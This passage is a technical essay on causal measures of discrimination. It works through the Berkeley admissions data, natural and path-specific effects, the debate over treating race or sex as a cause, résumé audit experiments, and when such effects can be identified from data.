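The Berkeley admissions data allow a full calculation. R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* covers 4,526 applicants to the six largest departments, which admitted 1,198 of 2,691 men (44.5%) and 557 of 1,835 women (30.4%), a gap of 14.2 percentage points. The University of Toronto's *The Berkeley Graduate Admissions Data* gives the counts for each department. Their origin is slightly unclear because Bickel and colleagues did not print them explicitly in their 1975 article, according to the documentation of *UCB_applicants*, a version of the data with one row per applicant.

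Let A be sex, R the department and Y the decision. We treat the department as resolving, as Kilbertus and colleagues do. We also assume no confounding between any two of these variables, so the average of Y(man, R(woman)) is the average of the men's admission rates across departments, weighted by the number of women who applied to each. That is, we leave every woman in the department she chose and admit her at the men's rate there. This calculation is a case of the mediation formula, which expresses natural effects in terms of observed data.

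The last two columns of the table give the resulting change in the number of people admitted, rounded to whole people.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women at men's rates | Men at women's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62.1%) | 89 of 108 (82.4%) | −22 | +168 |
| B | 353 of 560 (63.0%) | 17 of 25 (68.0%) | −1 | +28 |
| C | 120 of 325 (36.9%) | 202 of 593 (34.1%) | +17 | −9 |
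| D | 138 of 417 (33.1%) | 131 of 375 (34.9%) | −7 | +8 |
| E | 53 of 191 (27.7%) | 94 of 393 (23.9%) | +15 | −7 |
| F | 22 of 373 (5.9%) | 24 of 341 (7.0%) | −4 | +4 |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (44.5%) | 557 of 1,835 (30.4%) | −2 | +191 |

If the departments had admitted women at the men's rates, they would have admitted 555 women instead of 557. The women's overall rate would have fallen from 30.35% to 30.25%, so the NDE with women as the baseline is about −0.1 points. The NIE is 14.3 points, and the two sum to the total effect of 14.2. Under these assumptions, essentially the whole gap in favour of men passes through the choice of department.

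#### The result depends on the baseline

With men as the baseline, every man stays in his department but is admitted at the women's rate there. The number of men admitted rises from 1,198 to 1,389, and their overall admission rate from 44.5% to 51.6%, so the NDE of being a woman is +7.1 points. The choice of baseline affects more than the sign, since flipping the sign of the NDE with women as the baseline would give +0.1 points.

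Department A accounts for most of the discrepancy. It admitted women at a rate 20 points higher than men, but only 6% of the women applied there, compared with 31% of the men. Swapping the two rates therefore raises the chance of admission for many more men than it lowers it for women. Sampling error doesn't explain the discrepancy. If we treat each decision as an independent draw, the standard errors are about 1.6 points for the −0.1 and 2.5 points for the +7.1. From the same table, an analyst could report no detectable direct effect with women as the baseline, or a clear advantage for women with men as the baseline.

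Odds ratios do not remove the problem. The direct effect is 0.995 with women as the baseline and 1.33 with men.

Definitions of the indirect effect also differ in their baseline. Pearl's NIE keeps A at its baseline value and changes only R, so it equals E[Y(a′, R(a))] − E[Y(a′)]. In this example, women would apply to the departments that men chose but still be admitted at the women's rates. Their overall rate would rise to 51.6%, an indirect effect of 21.3 points. Adding the direct effect of −0.1 gives 21.2, which is 7 points more than the total effect. The sum is too large because moving into department A helps a woman more than it helps a man, and Pearl's NIE counts all of the woman's benefit as indirect. In his own theorem, the total effect is the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from a back to a′, which is equivalent to adding the NIE as defined above. *Path-Specific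 Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) also defines the average indirect effect so that the direct and indirect effects sum to the total.

The right baseline depends on the question. To learn how its female applicants would have fared if treated as men were, a university should take women as the baseline. To assess a complaint from male applicants, it should start from men and the departments they chose. Reporting both numbers seems sensible, at least when they differ as much as they do here.

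#### Departments that favour different sexes can cancel

The −0.1 is the net result of differences within departments that nearly cancel. At the men's rates, departments C and E would have admitted 32 more women, and the other four would have admitted 34 fewer. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* that a zero NDE does not imply equal treatment in every department, because one department can favour men and another women.

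Under the no-confounding assumption, the gaps within departments are the controlled direct effects. Being a man changes the chance of admission by −20.3 percentage points in department A, −5.0 in B, +2.9 in C, −1.8 in D, +3.8 in E and −1.1 in F. The gaps in C and E are small enough to be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that anyone there favoured men. The gap in A is about five standard errors from zero, but it contributes little to the NDE for women because few women applied there.

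For a more extreme case, suppose women apply in equal numbers to two departments, one of which admits 60% of men and 40% of women while the other does the reverse. With women as the baseline, the NDE is exactly zero, although sex changes every applicant's chance of admission by 20 points. The second department's preference for women does little for a woman rejected by the first.

### Criteria for individuals

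One way to address the problem of averaging is to compare the decisions for each person and require them to be equal in every case. Chiappa and Gillam do this in their definition of path-specific counterfactual fairness. A decision is fair towards an individual if it is the same as the one they would have received had their protected attribute been different along the unfair paths only, with its influence along the fair paths unchanged.

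Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give a similar definition in an appendix, with Berkeley as the example. Their main criterion requires the whole influence of the protected attribute on a person's prediction to vanish. For Berkeley they thought this too strict, because they regarded the choice of course as being under the applicant's control. The relaxed criterion begins with a list of unfair paths and then holds fixed, at their observed values, all the features that lie on none of those paths. In the notation used here, with R as the only such feature, the requirement for a person with A = a, R = r and X = x is

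P(Ŷ(a, r) = y | A = a, R = r, X = x) = P(Ŷ(a′, r) = y | A = a, R = r, X = x)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. The part after the vertical bar is what we know about the person, and it tells us something about their noise terms.

In the running example, a person with A = 1, R = 3 and X = 4 has a prediction of 5, and the equations give U1 = 1 and U2 = −2. If we keep R at 3 and set A to 0, the proxy falls to 3 − 2 = 1 and the prediction falls to 3.5, so the predictor fails the criterion. In this linear model everyone's prediction changes by the same 1.5 points, so the individual comparison adds nothing to the NDE. It matters a great deal in the example with two departments, where the criterion fails for every applicant even though the NDE is zero. The comparison also starts from each person's own attribute and value of R, so we don't need to choose one baseline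 group for everybody.

The definitions of Chiappa and Gillam and of Kusner and colleagues can give different answers when a feature lies on both a fair and an unfair path. Let M = A + U3 be a proxy, let L = 2A + M, and let the prediction Ŷ be L. Suppose that A → L → Ŷ is fair and A → M → L → Ŷ is unfair. Chiappa and Gillam change A only along the arrow into M, so the prediction rises by 1 when A increases by 1. Kusner and colleagues hold fixed only features that lie on no unfair path. L lies on an unfair path, so it is not held fixed, and the prediction rises by 3. Their rule therefore also forbids the 2 points that come through the fair path. Changing A only along chosen arrows avoids this, but it requires an equation, or a good approximation to one, for every feature that needs correcting.

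Checking either criterion on real decisions is harder than computing an average. Bhadane and colleagues prove that, if there is no confounding in the Berkeley case, testing the criterion of Kusner and colleagues amounts to testing whether each department admits men and women at the same rate. In the six-department counts, department A clearly fails this test because it admitted women at a higher rate, even though the NDE for women is close to zero. That higher rate might instead reflect unusually strong qualifications among the few women who applied there, but assuming no confounding rules out this explanation.

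Equal rates would not have shown that each applicant was treated fairly, either. Bhadane and colleagues construct a university in which the decision depends on sex, department and a fair coin, combined so that changing an applicant's sex always reverses the decision. Every department admits half of its men and half of its women. Since the coin is hidden, each applicant's chance of admission is one half whichever sex we assign, and the equation above holds. But by Chiappa and Gillam's definition, the university treats every applicant unfairly. Kusner and colleagues mention a stricter form of their main criterion, in which the two predictions must be equal with probability 1 and not merely have the same distribution. If we applied this form with department held fixed, the university would violate it too, but no admissions record could show the violation.

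## Can race or sex be treated as a cause?

Every calculation so far has changed a person's race or sex while keeping their noise terms fixed. The algebra works for any variable we label A, so it cannot show that "the same person with a different race" has a definite meaning. The NDE requires an answer, or at least a stated assumption, about what would happen to a person if their race or sex were different. It also requires the attribute to be separate from the resolving variables, so that it can change while they stay the same.

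US courts assume that a person's race or sex could have been different while everything else about them stayed the same. In a 2020 ruling on sex discrimination, the Supreme Court described a test in which judges "change one thing at a time" and see whether the outcome changes. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) quote the ruling in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* as an example of how widely people rely on this idea. Many statisticians doubt that a person's race could have been different in any definite sense, and other critics doubt that race and sex are separate from things like schooling and choice of department.

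### Attributes that nobody can change

The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin are known for the slogan "no causation without manipulation". *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) sets out the objection behind it, roughly as follows.

1. The effect of a treatment on a person is the difference between that person's outcome with the treatment and without it.
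2. This difference has a meaning only if the same person could have been in either situation.
3. People have their race from birth, and nobody can change it at the moment when an employer reads an application or a police officer stops a car.
4. Someone who had been of another race since birth would have lived a different life, so they would not be the same applicant or driver.
5. Therefore a person's race has no definite effect on the decision.

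Kohler-Hausmann compares this with asking how many people would have taken the Washington metro on 20 January 2017 if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated that day. Swapping the presidents would require changing the past, because people would have had to vote differently and other events before the election might have had to change too. Similarly, a white version of a black applicant would probably have had different schools, neighbours and jobs.

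The usual reply is that the objection confuses defining an effect with measuring it. The economist James Heckman made this point against Holland. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) attributes a similar position to Pearl, that we can define an intervention without any physical means of carrying it out. Researchers aren't allowed to make people smoke, but they still estimate the effects of smoking by comparing similar people who do and don't smoke. For Loftus and colleagues, "if their race had been different" need only mean comparing two hypothetical individuals with the same background variables and different values of A.

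This seems right, but the counterfactual is then only as definite as the model. In the running example, A comes before the test score and the proxy, so setting A to 1 gives the person a different life from the start. The noise terms U1 and U2 stand for whatever about the person would have been the same in both lives. One analyst might count a liking for mathematics as noise and another as an effect of sex, and they could get different direct effects from the same data. For smoking, we can at least describe a trial that would settle such a disagreement, even though it would be unethical to run.

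### Changing what the decision-maker sees

James Greiner and Rubin proposed a way around the problem in 2011, which is to change the race that the decision-maker perceives instead of the applicant's race. The decision-maker then receives the treatment at a definite time, and we can hold fixed whatever happened to the applicant earlier without contradiction. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* gives two examples that researchers have described as well-defined interventions: the race that people report on job applications, and the race randomly assigned to fictitious patients whom a clinician then diagnoses.

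Résumé experiments work this way. In the best-known one, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in answer to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave each résumé a name common among white Americans, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, or one common among black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. They also varied the quality of the résumés. The percentages of résumés that led to a callback were:

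| | Weaker résumés | Stronger résumés | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-sounding name | 8.50 | 10.79 | 9.65 |
| Black-sounding name | 6.19 | 6.70 | 6.45 |
| Difference | 2.31 | 4.09 | 3.20 |

White-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks overall, and a better résumé helped them more.

The experiment estimates the effect of a name on an employer's response when the rest of the résumé stays the same. This differs from the effect of the applicant's race. The effect of the name leaves out any influence of race on schooling or work history, because the researchers wrote those parts of the résumé. It also includes the effects of everything else that employers infer from the name. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann 2024) cites studies in which distinctively black names triggered beliefs about social class and criminal records. The political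 scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow point out that researchers control only the signal. An employer might not notice the name or connect it with race.

The result is not a natural direct effect either. Each column of the table estimates a controlled direct effect, with résumé quality held at one level, and the overall figure averages these effects over the résumés the researchers chose to send. The NDE would weight the effects by the résumés that real applicants in the baseline group have. If 80% of those résumés were weaker, the difference would be 2.7 points, and if 80% were stronger, it would be 3.7.

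If the treatment is placed at the moment of perception, the choice of that moment also matters. In a lawsuit against the sheriff's office of Alamance County, North Carolina, the government's expert used records of 20,059 traffic stops to estimate how being Latino affected whether a driver got a warning, a citation or an arrest. The judge objected that the expert had not adjusted for factors such as drivers' behaviour towards the deputies. But a deputy sees that behaviour only after the stop begins. A prejudiced deputy might provoke bad behaviour, or record it afterwards to justify an arrest, and adjusting for it would then hide some of the discrimination.

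For some decisions, there is no suitable moment to change the race that the decision-maker perceives. Kohler-Hausmann notes that police commanders who decide where to send officers already know who lives in each neighbourhood. This means nobody can show them the same city with the residents' races switched.

### Race and sex as social categories

Kohler-Hausmann's own objection would remain even if we could change people's race at will. It starts from the view that race is socially constructed, meaning that racial categories come from a history of social practices, such as slavery, segregation and immigration law, rather than from biology. Mossé and colleagues, who reject the conclusion, state the argument in four steps, lightly paraphrased here.

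1. Someone suffers direct racial discrimination only if their race causes them to be treated worse.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is modular, which means that we can intervene on it separately from the other variables.
3. Race consists partly of the things that the model lists as its effects, such as names, schooling and employment, so we cannot intervene on it separately.
4. Therefore causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

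Modularity is built into the definition of an intervention, which replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to show how it can fail. Suppose a graph has arrows from "Catholic" to attending Mass, accepting the authority of the pope and believing in the resurrection. An analyst who wants the direct effect of being Catholic would hold all three fixed. But these beliefs and practices are much of what Catholicism is, so it is hard to say what would be causing any remaining effect. They accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass, but argue that the category would have a different meaning if Catholics in general worshipped on Saturdays at a temple. They compare this to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule and still asking about the properties of water.

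They make the same claim about Berkeley. They call math "a male-y thing," meaning that part of being a man or a woman in our society is being considered suited or unsuited to mathematics. If so, the choice of department partly constitutes sex, and the arrow from sex to department is a mistake.

Their moral argument for this view compares sex with earlobe shape. An admissions officer who turns away people with attached earlobes is behaving irrationally and perhaps unkindly, but we wouldn't have laws against it. Rejecting women is a different sort of wrong because sex affects which careers people are encouraged to pursue, how others see them and what they are paid. A graph that separates sex from these effects treats it as a bare physical trait, like earlobe shape, and loses the reason for caring about the direct effect.

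Hu and Kohler-Hausmann then ask why it should matter how women would be treated in a world where men and women applied to mathematics departments in equal numbers, since the question is whether admissions are discriminatory in this one. This is a fair challenge to the indirect effect, which changes people's departments. It is less damaging to the NDE. For the women who actually applied, R(woman) is just the department they chose, so the average

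E[Y(man, R(woman)) − Y(woman) | A = woman]

changes only the sex of the applicant and leaves the pattern of applications alone. The NDE for the whole population also depends on which department each man would have chosen as a woman, and there the objection applies in full. The two averages were equal for Berkeley only because we assumed no confounding.

Dividing an effect into separate causal paths doesn't avoid the problem. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) observes that methods based on path-specific effects still switch race from white to black at the top of a causal diagram and trace the consequences through it.

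### When identical files describe different candidates

The objection also applies to experiments that change only the perceived attribute, because no version of a résumé is neutral. Kohler-Hausmann asks how a researcher would give a black and a white applicant the same education. Listing a high school diploma for both may not be enough, because segregation has left many black neighbourhoods with worse schools, and an employer may therefore value the black applicant's diploma less. Naming a mostly white school for both raises other questions about the black applicant.

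Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers to specify what they think people perceive when they perceive race. If people perceive only skin colour or ancestry, two files with the same record but different races describe candidates who differ only in that respect. If what people perceive includes beliefs and stereotypes, race also affects how they read the rest of the file. In one psychological study they cite, people were more likely to see a shove as violent when a black man did it. Similarly, a prosecutor may be surprised that a black arrestee has no earlier arrests but think nothing of it when the arrestee is white.

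Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this argument to a study by Johann Gaebler and colleagues, who found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged black and white arrestees at similar rates when the charges, prior arrests and other recorded details were the same. Gaebler and colleagues concluded that perceived race had little effect on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this is evidence of fair treatment only if equal records ought to lead to equal charges. Someone who thinks prosecutors should adjust for heavier policing of black neighbourhoods would reject that premise. This is the same dispute about which resolving variables to accept, applied here to what a prosecutor may consider when charging.

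The effect of swapping names is still well defined. Employers called Emily and Greg more often, and because the names were randomly assigned, they caused the difference. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that such experiments can be evidence of discrimination. But on this account, they are evidence because most people think applicants with those credentials deserve the same response whatever their race, and that judgment cannot come from the experiment.

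### Defending race as a cause

The argument from social construction depends on how much we include in the category. Mossé and colleagues distinguish "thin" constructionists, who think a person's race depends only on appearance and ancestry, from "thick" ones, who add social facts such as housing, employment and culture. The problem arises only on the thick view, because on the thin view schooling is separate from race and can be a mediator in the ordinary way.

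Mossé and colleagues accept the thick view for the sake of argument and still defend causal models. They put race in one model and its constituents in another, less abstract one. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson object. We can say that it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red. Changing an object's colour from red to blue always changes its shade too, but this is no reason to deny that redness causes pecking. The two descriptions agree as long as every change from a shade of red to a shade of blue has the same effect on the bird.

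Race would then be a cause in the abstract model, and changing it would mean changing some of its constituents in the detailed one. This works well if all the possible changes have nearly the same effect. For race that is far from certain, since changing an applicant's name and changing the neighbourhood they grew up in could affect an employer differently. The NDE has a further problem if R is a constituent of race, because holding R fixed while changing A then changes only part of a person's race. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that their framework still requires judgments about which comparisons matter, and they present it as a way of stating those judgments precisely.

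Sen and Wasow treat race as a "bundle of sticks" and prefer to study one stick that can vary, such as a name, a dialect or a neighbourhood. This gives each experiment a clear treatment. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the effect of one stick may depend on the rest of the bundle. That seems true, but it limits how far a result generalises rather than making the result meaningless.

VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, propose a different approach that doesn't require imagining a change in anyone's race. They consider studies that compare racial groups while adjusting for socioeconomic status early in life. They show that, under suitable conditions, the remaining difference is the inequality that would persist if the groups had the same distribution of early socioeconomic status. The hypothetical intervention is on family income or neighbourhood,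 which governments can influence. They also discuss a stronger interpretation, in which the effect of race is the joint effect of skin colour, parents' appearance, genetic background and cultural context, but it requires all of these to be manipulable, at least hypothetically.

Under the weaker reading, we can obtain the NDE in the running example without changing anyone's race. With λ = 0, if everyone in the group with A = 1 received a test score drawn at random from the scores of the group with A = 0, and the proxy responded, the average score would be 0 in both groups. The proxy would still be 3 points higher in the group with A = 1, so that group's predictions would be 1.5 higher on average, which equals the NDE. Kohler-Hausmann doubts we can assume that the other relationships would stay the same in a society without such a large inequality. This doubt is reasonable for a whole country,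 but much less so for a programme that helps a few thousand families.

### Predictors, decision-makers and societies

How much these objections matter depends on what produces the outcome. They matter least for a predictor that reads race from a recorded field. A developer can change the entry, leave the other inputs alone and run the function again. This is a real manipulation, and the inputs are modular because the function accepts any combination of them. Changing the entry also reveals whether the predictor has learned to weight credentials differently for different groups. Suppose it counts each point on the job test as half a point when A = 1. Changing the entry from 0 to 1 then lowers the prediction for anyone with a positive test score, and the developer can see why in the equation.

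But this test measures only the arrow from A to Ŷ, so in the running example it misses the 1.5 points that come through the proxy X. If X records a person's neighbourhood, those points depend on where that person would have lived if they had been of another race. That is a claim about society, and all the objections above apply to it. If a predictor doesn't use race, changing the race field is impossible or has no effect, so the whole NDE comes through X, where the causal claim is more doubtful. An auditor can defend that claim as a comparison between groups, as VanderWeele and Robinson suggest, or as a consequence of a stated causal model, but neither defence makes it a fact about a particular applicant that anyone could check.

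Human decision-makers fall between these cases. An employer's response to a signal of race is a definite effect that experimenters can measure. The same is true of a language model's response to the name at the top of a résumé. For people in the baseline group, whose résumés already contain R(a′), we can define a direct effect by changing the signal, without specifying how they would have grown up had their race been different. But we have to choose a signal, and two signals of the same race can give different effects.

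The NDE is hardest to defend for outcomes that accumulate over a lifetime, such as earnings or health. These outcomes don't depend on one person perceiving the attribute at one moment, and a thick constructionist would count nearly every mediator as part of race or sex. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) raise the practical question in the subtitle of their *Rejoinder*, "Upon What to Intervene?" For such outcomes, a researcher who can name the circumstance to be equalised estimates a clearer quantity than one who reports the effect of race itself.

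## Effects along several paths, and when data can determine them

The NDE separates only the paths that bypass the resolving variables from the rest. We need a finer division to measure discrimination at the construction firm that Nabi and Shpitser describe. The firm may use a strength test but should not consider an applicant's number of children, so we need the effect of sex along some paths and not others. We also need to know whether we can determine that effect from hiring records. We avoided this question in the Berkeley calculation by assuming that nothing confounded sex, department and admission.

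### Choosing the paths

A path-specific effect is the average change in the outcome when A takes the value a along chosen paths and the baseline value a′ along all others. Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, gives a rule for writing the nested counterfactual by working backwards from the outcome.

1. List the parents of Y.
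2. If A is one of them, give it the value a if the arrow A → Y is a chosen path, and a′ if not.
3. For every other parent V, take the chosen paths that end in V → Y, cut off that last arrow, and apply the same rule to V.
4. Continue until only A and variables that A does not influence remain.

At the construction firm, let A be sex, with men as the baseline, M the number of children, W the strength test result and Y a hiring score. Sex may affect all three of the others, children may affect the test and the score, and the test affects the score. Here is an invented linear model with A = 1 for women:

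- M = A + U_M
- W = −4A − M + U_W
- Y = −2A − 3M + W

| Path | Effect on the score | Fair? |
|---|---|---|
| A → Y | −2 | no |
| A → M → Y | −3 | no |
| A → M → W → Y | −1 | disputed |
| A → W → Y | −4 | yes |

The disputed path exists because parents may have less time to train. If we count it as unfair, the rule gives Y(a, M(a), W(a′, M(a))). The firm sees a woman with the number of children she would have as a woman, and with the test result she would get as a man with that many children. The unfair effect is E[Y(a, M(a), W(a′, M(a)))] − E[Y(a′)] = −6. If we count the disputed path as fair, the unfair effect is −5, which is also the NDE with the test as the only resolving variable.

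Nabi and Shpitser give a different formula for this case, the effect along A → W → Y alone, and call it the effect to minimise. This looks like a slip, because they describe the strength test as a reasonable requirement, and minimising that effect would remove the 4 points the firm can justify and leave the 6 it can't.

### From counterfactuals to data

An effect is identified if we can compute it from the distribution of the observed data under the stated causal assumptions. For the NDE with a resolving variable R and background covariates C, the usual assumptions are:

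- Consistency: a person with A = a and R = r has the outcome Y(a, r), and a person with A = a has the mediator value R(a).
- No unmeasured confounding: among people with the same C, the counterfactual outcomes Y(a, r) are independent of the actual A and R, and R(a′) is independent of the actual A.
- Positivity: both values of A occur at every value of C, and every value of R that occurs under a′ also occurs under a. If women applied to a department that no man ever chose, there would be no men's admission rate to apply to them.
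- Cross-world independence: Y(a, r) and R(a′) are independent among people with the same C.

Steen and Vansteelandt (2018) derive the mediation formula from these assumptions in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*. With covariates, the steps are as follows, where every sum runs over r and c.

1. Divide people by their covariates and by the value of R they would have under a′:
   E[Y(a, R(a′))] = Σ E[Y(a, r) | R(a′) = r, c] p(R(a′) = r | c) p(c)
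2. Cross-world independence lets us drop R(a′) = r from the condition:
   = Σ E[Y(a, r) | c] p(R(a′) = r | c) p(c)
3. Because there is no unmeasured confounding, we can restrict each factor to people who actually have the relevant values:
   = Σ E[Y(a, r) | a, r, c] p(R(a′) = r | a′, c) p(c)
4. By consistency, these people's counterfactual values are their observed ones:
   = Σ E[Y | a, r, c] p(r | a′, c) p(c)

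Positivity ensures that the conditional averages in the last two lines exist. The same steps with a′ in both places give E[Y(a′)], and subtracting it leaves

NDE = Σ (E[Y | a, r, c] − E[Y | a′, r, c]) p(r | a′, c) p(c)

In words, we compare the two groups among people with the same R and C, then average the differences over the values of R that the baseline group has.

The edge g-formula extends this to chosen paths when there are no hidden common causes. We write the joint distribution of the data as a product with one factor for each variable, given its parents. In the factor for a variable V, we set A to a if the arrow A → V begins a chosen path and to a′ if it doesn't, drop the factor for A itself, and sum over everything except Y. For the construction firm, with the disputed path counted as unfair, the result is

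E[Y(a, M(a), W(a′, M(a)))] = Σ E[Y | a, m, w, c] p(w | a′, m, c) p(m | a, c) p(c)

In the linear example, women have one more child on average, which lowers the test result by 1. If the noise terms have mean zero, the average score is −2 − 3 − 1 = −6 and the baseline average is 0.

### The assumption no ordinary experiment can check

Researchers can test three of the four assumptions, at least in principle, by randomising A and R. They cannot test the fourth, cross-world independence, this way because it concerns what the same person would do under two values of A. It follows automatically in a structural causal model with independent noise terms, so it is easy to overlook. Steen and Vansteelandt treat this automatic independence as a sign of how restrictive these models are.

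Suppose a university has two departments, and each suits half of the applicants. Any applicant would choose the department that suits them if they were a woman, but would choose by tossing a coin if they were a man. The university admits women by tossing a coin, but it admits a man if and only if he has applied to the department that suits him. Nobody records which department suits each applicant.

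Both departments then admit half of their men and half of their women. The rates stay at one half even if an experimenter assigns sex and department at random, so the mediation formula gives an NDE of zero. But if the women who applied were treated as men, all of them would get in, because they chose the right department. So with women as the baseline, the true NDE is +50 percentage points.

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, construct a medical case with the same structure. Patients' inclination to seek treatment affects whether they take a drug outside a trial, but inside the trial the drug is assigned at random. This inclination affects their eyesight only inside the trial, where a clinic offers treatment for side effects. The controlled direct effects are identified, but the NDE is not.

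If we drop cross-world independence and keep the other assumptions, the data still limit the answer, but not by much in the university example. For each department, the share of people for whom R(woman) is that department and who would be admitted there as men can be anything from 0 to one half, because both events have probability one half. Summed over the two departments, the admission rate for women treated as men could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the NDE lies between −50 and +50 points.

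Robins and colleagues propose avoiding the assumption by splitting A into separate components. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014) gives the example of nicotine-free cigarettes, which would let an experimenter remove the effect of nicotine while leaving the rest of smoking in place. In admissions, the components could be the sex that shaped an applicant's choice of department and the sex written on the form. Bhadane and colleagues quote Pearl's thought experiment in which female applicants keep their departments but change the sex on the form. At the imaginary university, this experiment would reveal the 50-point effect, provided that the form is the committee's only source of information about sex. When decisions are made from files, an auditor with enough access can therefore run an experiment instead of relying on an untestable assumption.

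### When one variable needs two values

The edge g-formula gives each arrow that leaves A a single value, so it works only if all the paths that begin with the same arrow belong to the same group. At the construction firm, this holds if the disputed path is unfair. Now suppose we call it fair, on the grounds that the firm may use the test whatever lies behind the result. Two paths that begin with the arrow A → M then fall into different groups:

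- A → M → Y (unfair)
- A → M → W → Y (fair)

The rule gives Y(a, M(a), W(a′, M(a′))), in which the applicant has M(a) children when the firm looks at the file and M(a′) children when training for the test. A variable that needs two values at once is called a recanting witness, after a witness who gives one account and then withdraws it. Chen Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that, in a structural model without hidden common causes, a path-specific effect is identified exactly when there is no recanting witness.

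The answer depends on how M(a) and M(a′) are related in the same person, but the data show only one of them for each person. Suppose half of the applicants of each sex have children, 10% of parents and 90% of other applicants pass the test, and the firm rejects only parents who fail. It so hires 55% of men and 55% of women, and two different explanations fit these records.

- Sex has no effect on who has children. Changing it along the unfair paths leaves the hiring rate at 55%, so the unfair effect is zero.
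- Sex reverses who has children, so everyone who would be a parent as a man would be childless as a woman, and the other way round. Half of the applicants are then childless in the firm's eyes, and it hires them all. The other half are parents who took the test as if they had no children, and 90% of them pass. The hiring rate is 95%, so the unfair effect is +40 points.

No amount of data on who has children, who passes and who gets hired can distinguish the two stories. A model with stronger assumptions can determine the answer. In the linear example, the unfair effect is −5 in any case because the contributions add together, but that answer depends on the assumption of linearity.

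*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) sets out which effects data can still determine when there are two mediators of this kind. For the construction firm, this means the data determine the effects along A → Y and A → W → Y separately, but the effects along the two paths through M only in combination.

Whether data can determine the effect can therefore depend on which convention we use to label paths as fair or discriminatory. In the loan example with segregated housing, Kilbertus and colleagues' skeptic accepts race → Zip code → income → loan but rejects race → Zip code → loan, which makes the Zip code a recanting witness. Zhang and colleagues count both paths as discriminatory, so under their convention the Zip code is not a recanting witness.

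Identification also depends on the order of the variables. In the running example, the NDE is identified because the proxy X comes after the test score R. If X affected R instead, X would be a recanting witness. An auditor should expect this problem often, because real credentials tend to come after neighbourhood and schooling have had their effects.

### Hidden common causes

A hidden common cause can produce the same conflict between two different variables. Shpitser draws a two-headed arrow between variables that share one. A district is a group of variables connected by such arrows, and a variable with none forms a district of its own. The simplest troublesome graph has these arrows:

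- A → R → Y
- A → Y
- R ↔ Y

The NDE requires A = a as an input to Y and A = a′ as an input to R, but R and Y are in the same district, which Shpitser calls a recanting district. People with R(a′) = r may differ in the hidden variable from people with R(a) = r, so we can't reliably use one group's outcomes to infer what would happen to the other.

Shpitser's criterion considers only the variables, apart from A, that lead to Y without passing through A. An effect has a recanting district if one district contains both a variable that A points directly to on a chosen path and a variable that A points directly to on another path. These can be the same variable, which is then a recanting witness. If there is no recanting district, the path-specific effect is identified exactly when the total effect is. Its formula is then the one for the total effect, with a replaced by a′ in the factors for districts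 that A points into on paths that were not chosen.

In Nabi and Shpitser's version of the construction example, the number of children (M) and the hiring decision (Y) share a hidden cause, so M and Y form one district and W another. If all the paths through M count as unfair, A takes the value a where it enters M and Y, and a′ where it enters W. A then has only one value within each district, so the formula given earlier still holds. But the effect of A → Y alone is no longer identified, because A would have to be a for Y and a′ for M, which are in the same district.

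In Shpitser's main example, from HIV treatment, a drug's side effects and the patient's survival both depend on the patient's general health, which nobody measures. The effect of the drug through adherence to treatment is still identified, as long as general health affects adherence only through variables that doctors record. If general health also affected adherence directly, adherence would join the same district as survival and the effect would not be identified. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) applies a similar condition to repeated treatments, which requires each treatment to take a single value in its direct effect on any given variable.

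### Berkeley without the no-confounding assumption

The statistician William Kruskal objected to the original Berkeley analysis because a factor such as an applicant's state of residence might affect both the choice of department and the admission decision. In an invented example, half of the applicants of each sex live in the state.

| Applicants | Department they choose | Admission rate | Rate there for the other sex from the same place |
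|---|---|---|---|
| Women from within the state | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Women from elsewhere | 2 | 50% | 80% |
| Men from elsewhere | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Men from within the state | 2 | 50% | 20% |

Each department admits half of its men and half of its women. The total effect is zero, and the mediation formula also gives an NDE of zero if residence is left out. But every woman's chance of admission would be 30 percentage points higher if the department treated her as a man.

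Bhadane and colleagues ask what the Berkeley data can show if such hidden causes may exist. They still assume that nothing confounds sex with either department or admission. If sex has no direct effect on the decision, it affects admission only through the department. Sex is then an instrumental variable, a variable that affects an outcome only through a treatment and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. Pearl showed that such a variable must satisfy certain inequalities. For every department d, they require

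P(d and admitted | man) + P(d and rejected | woman) ≤ 1

and the same with the sexes exchanged. To see why, imagine sending every applicant to department d. If sex has no direct effect, each person would be either admitted or rejected there, whichever sex they were. The men who chose d and got in are part of the first group, and the women who chose d and were turned away are part of the second. The two groups together make up the whole population, so the sum cannot exceed 1.

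Bhadane and colleagues consider three definitions of a fair university: there is no arrow from sex to admission, every controlled direct effect is zero, or sex makes no difference to any applicant in any department. These definitions are not equivalent, but with hidden confounding all three lead to the same test, the inequalities above. Bhadane and colleagues also prove that, with two sexes, two decisions and any finite number of departments, any data that satisfy the inequalities could have come from a university where sex has no direct effect.

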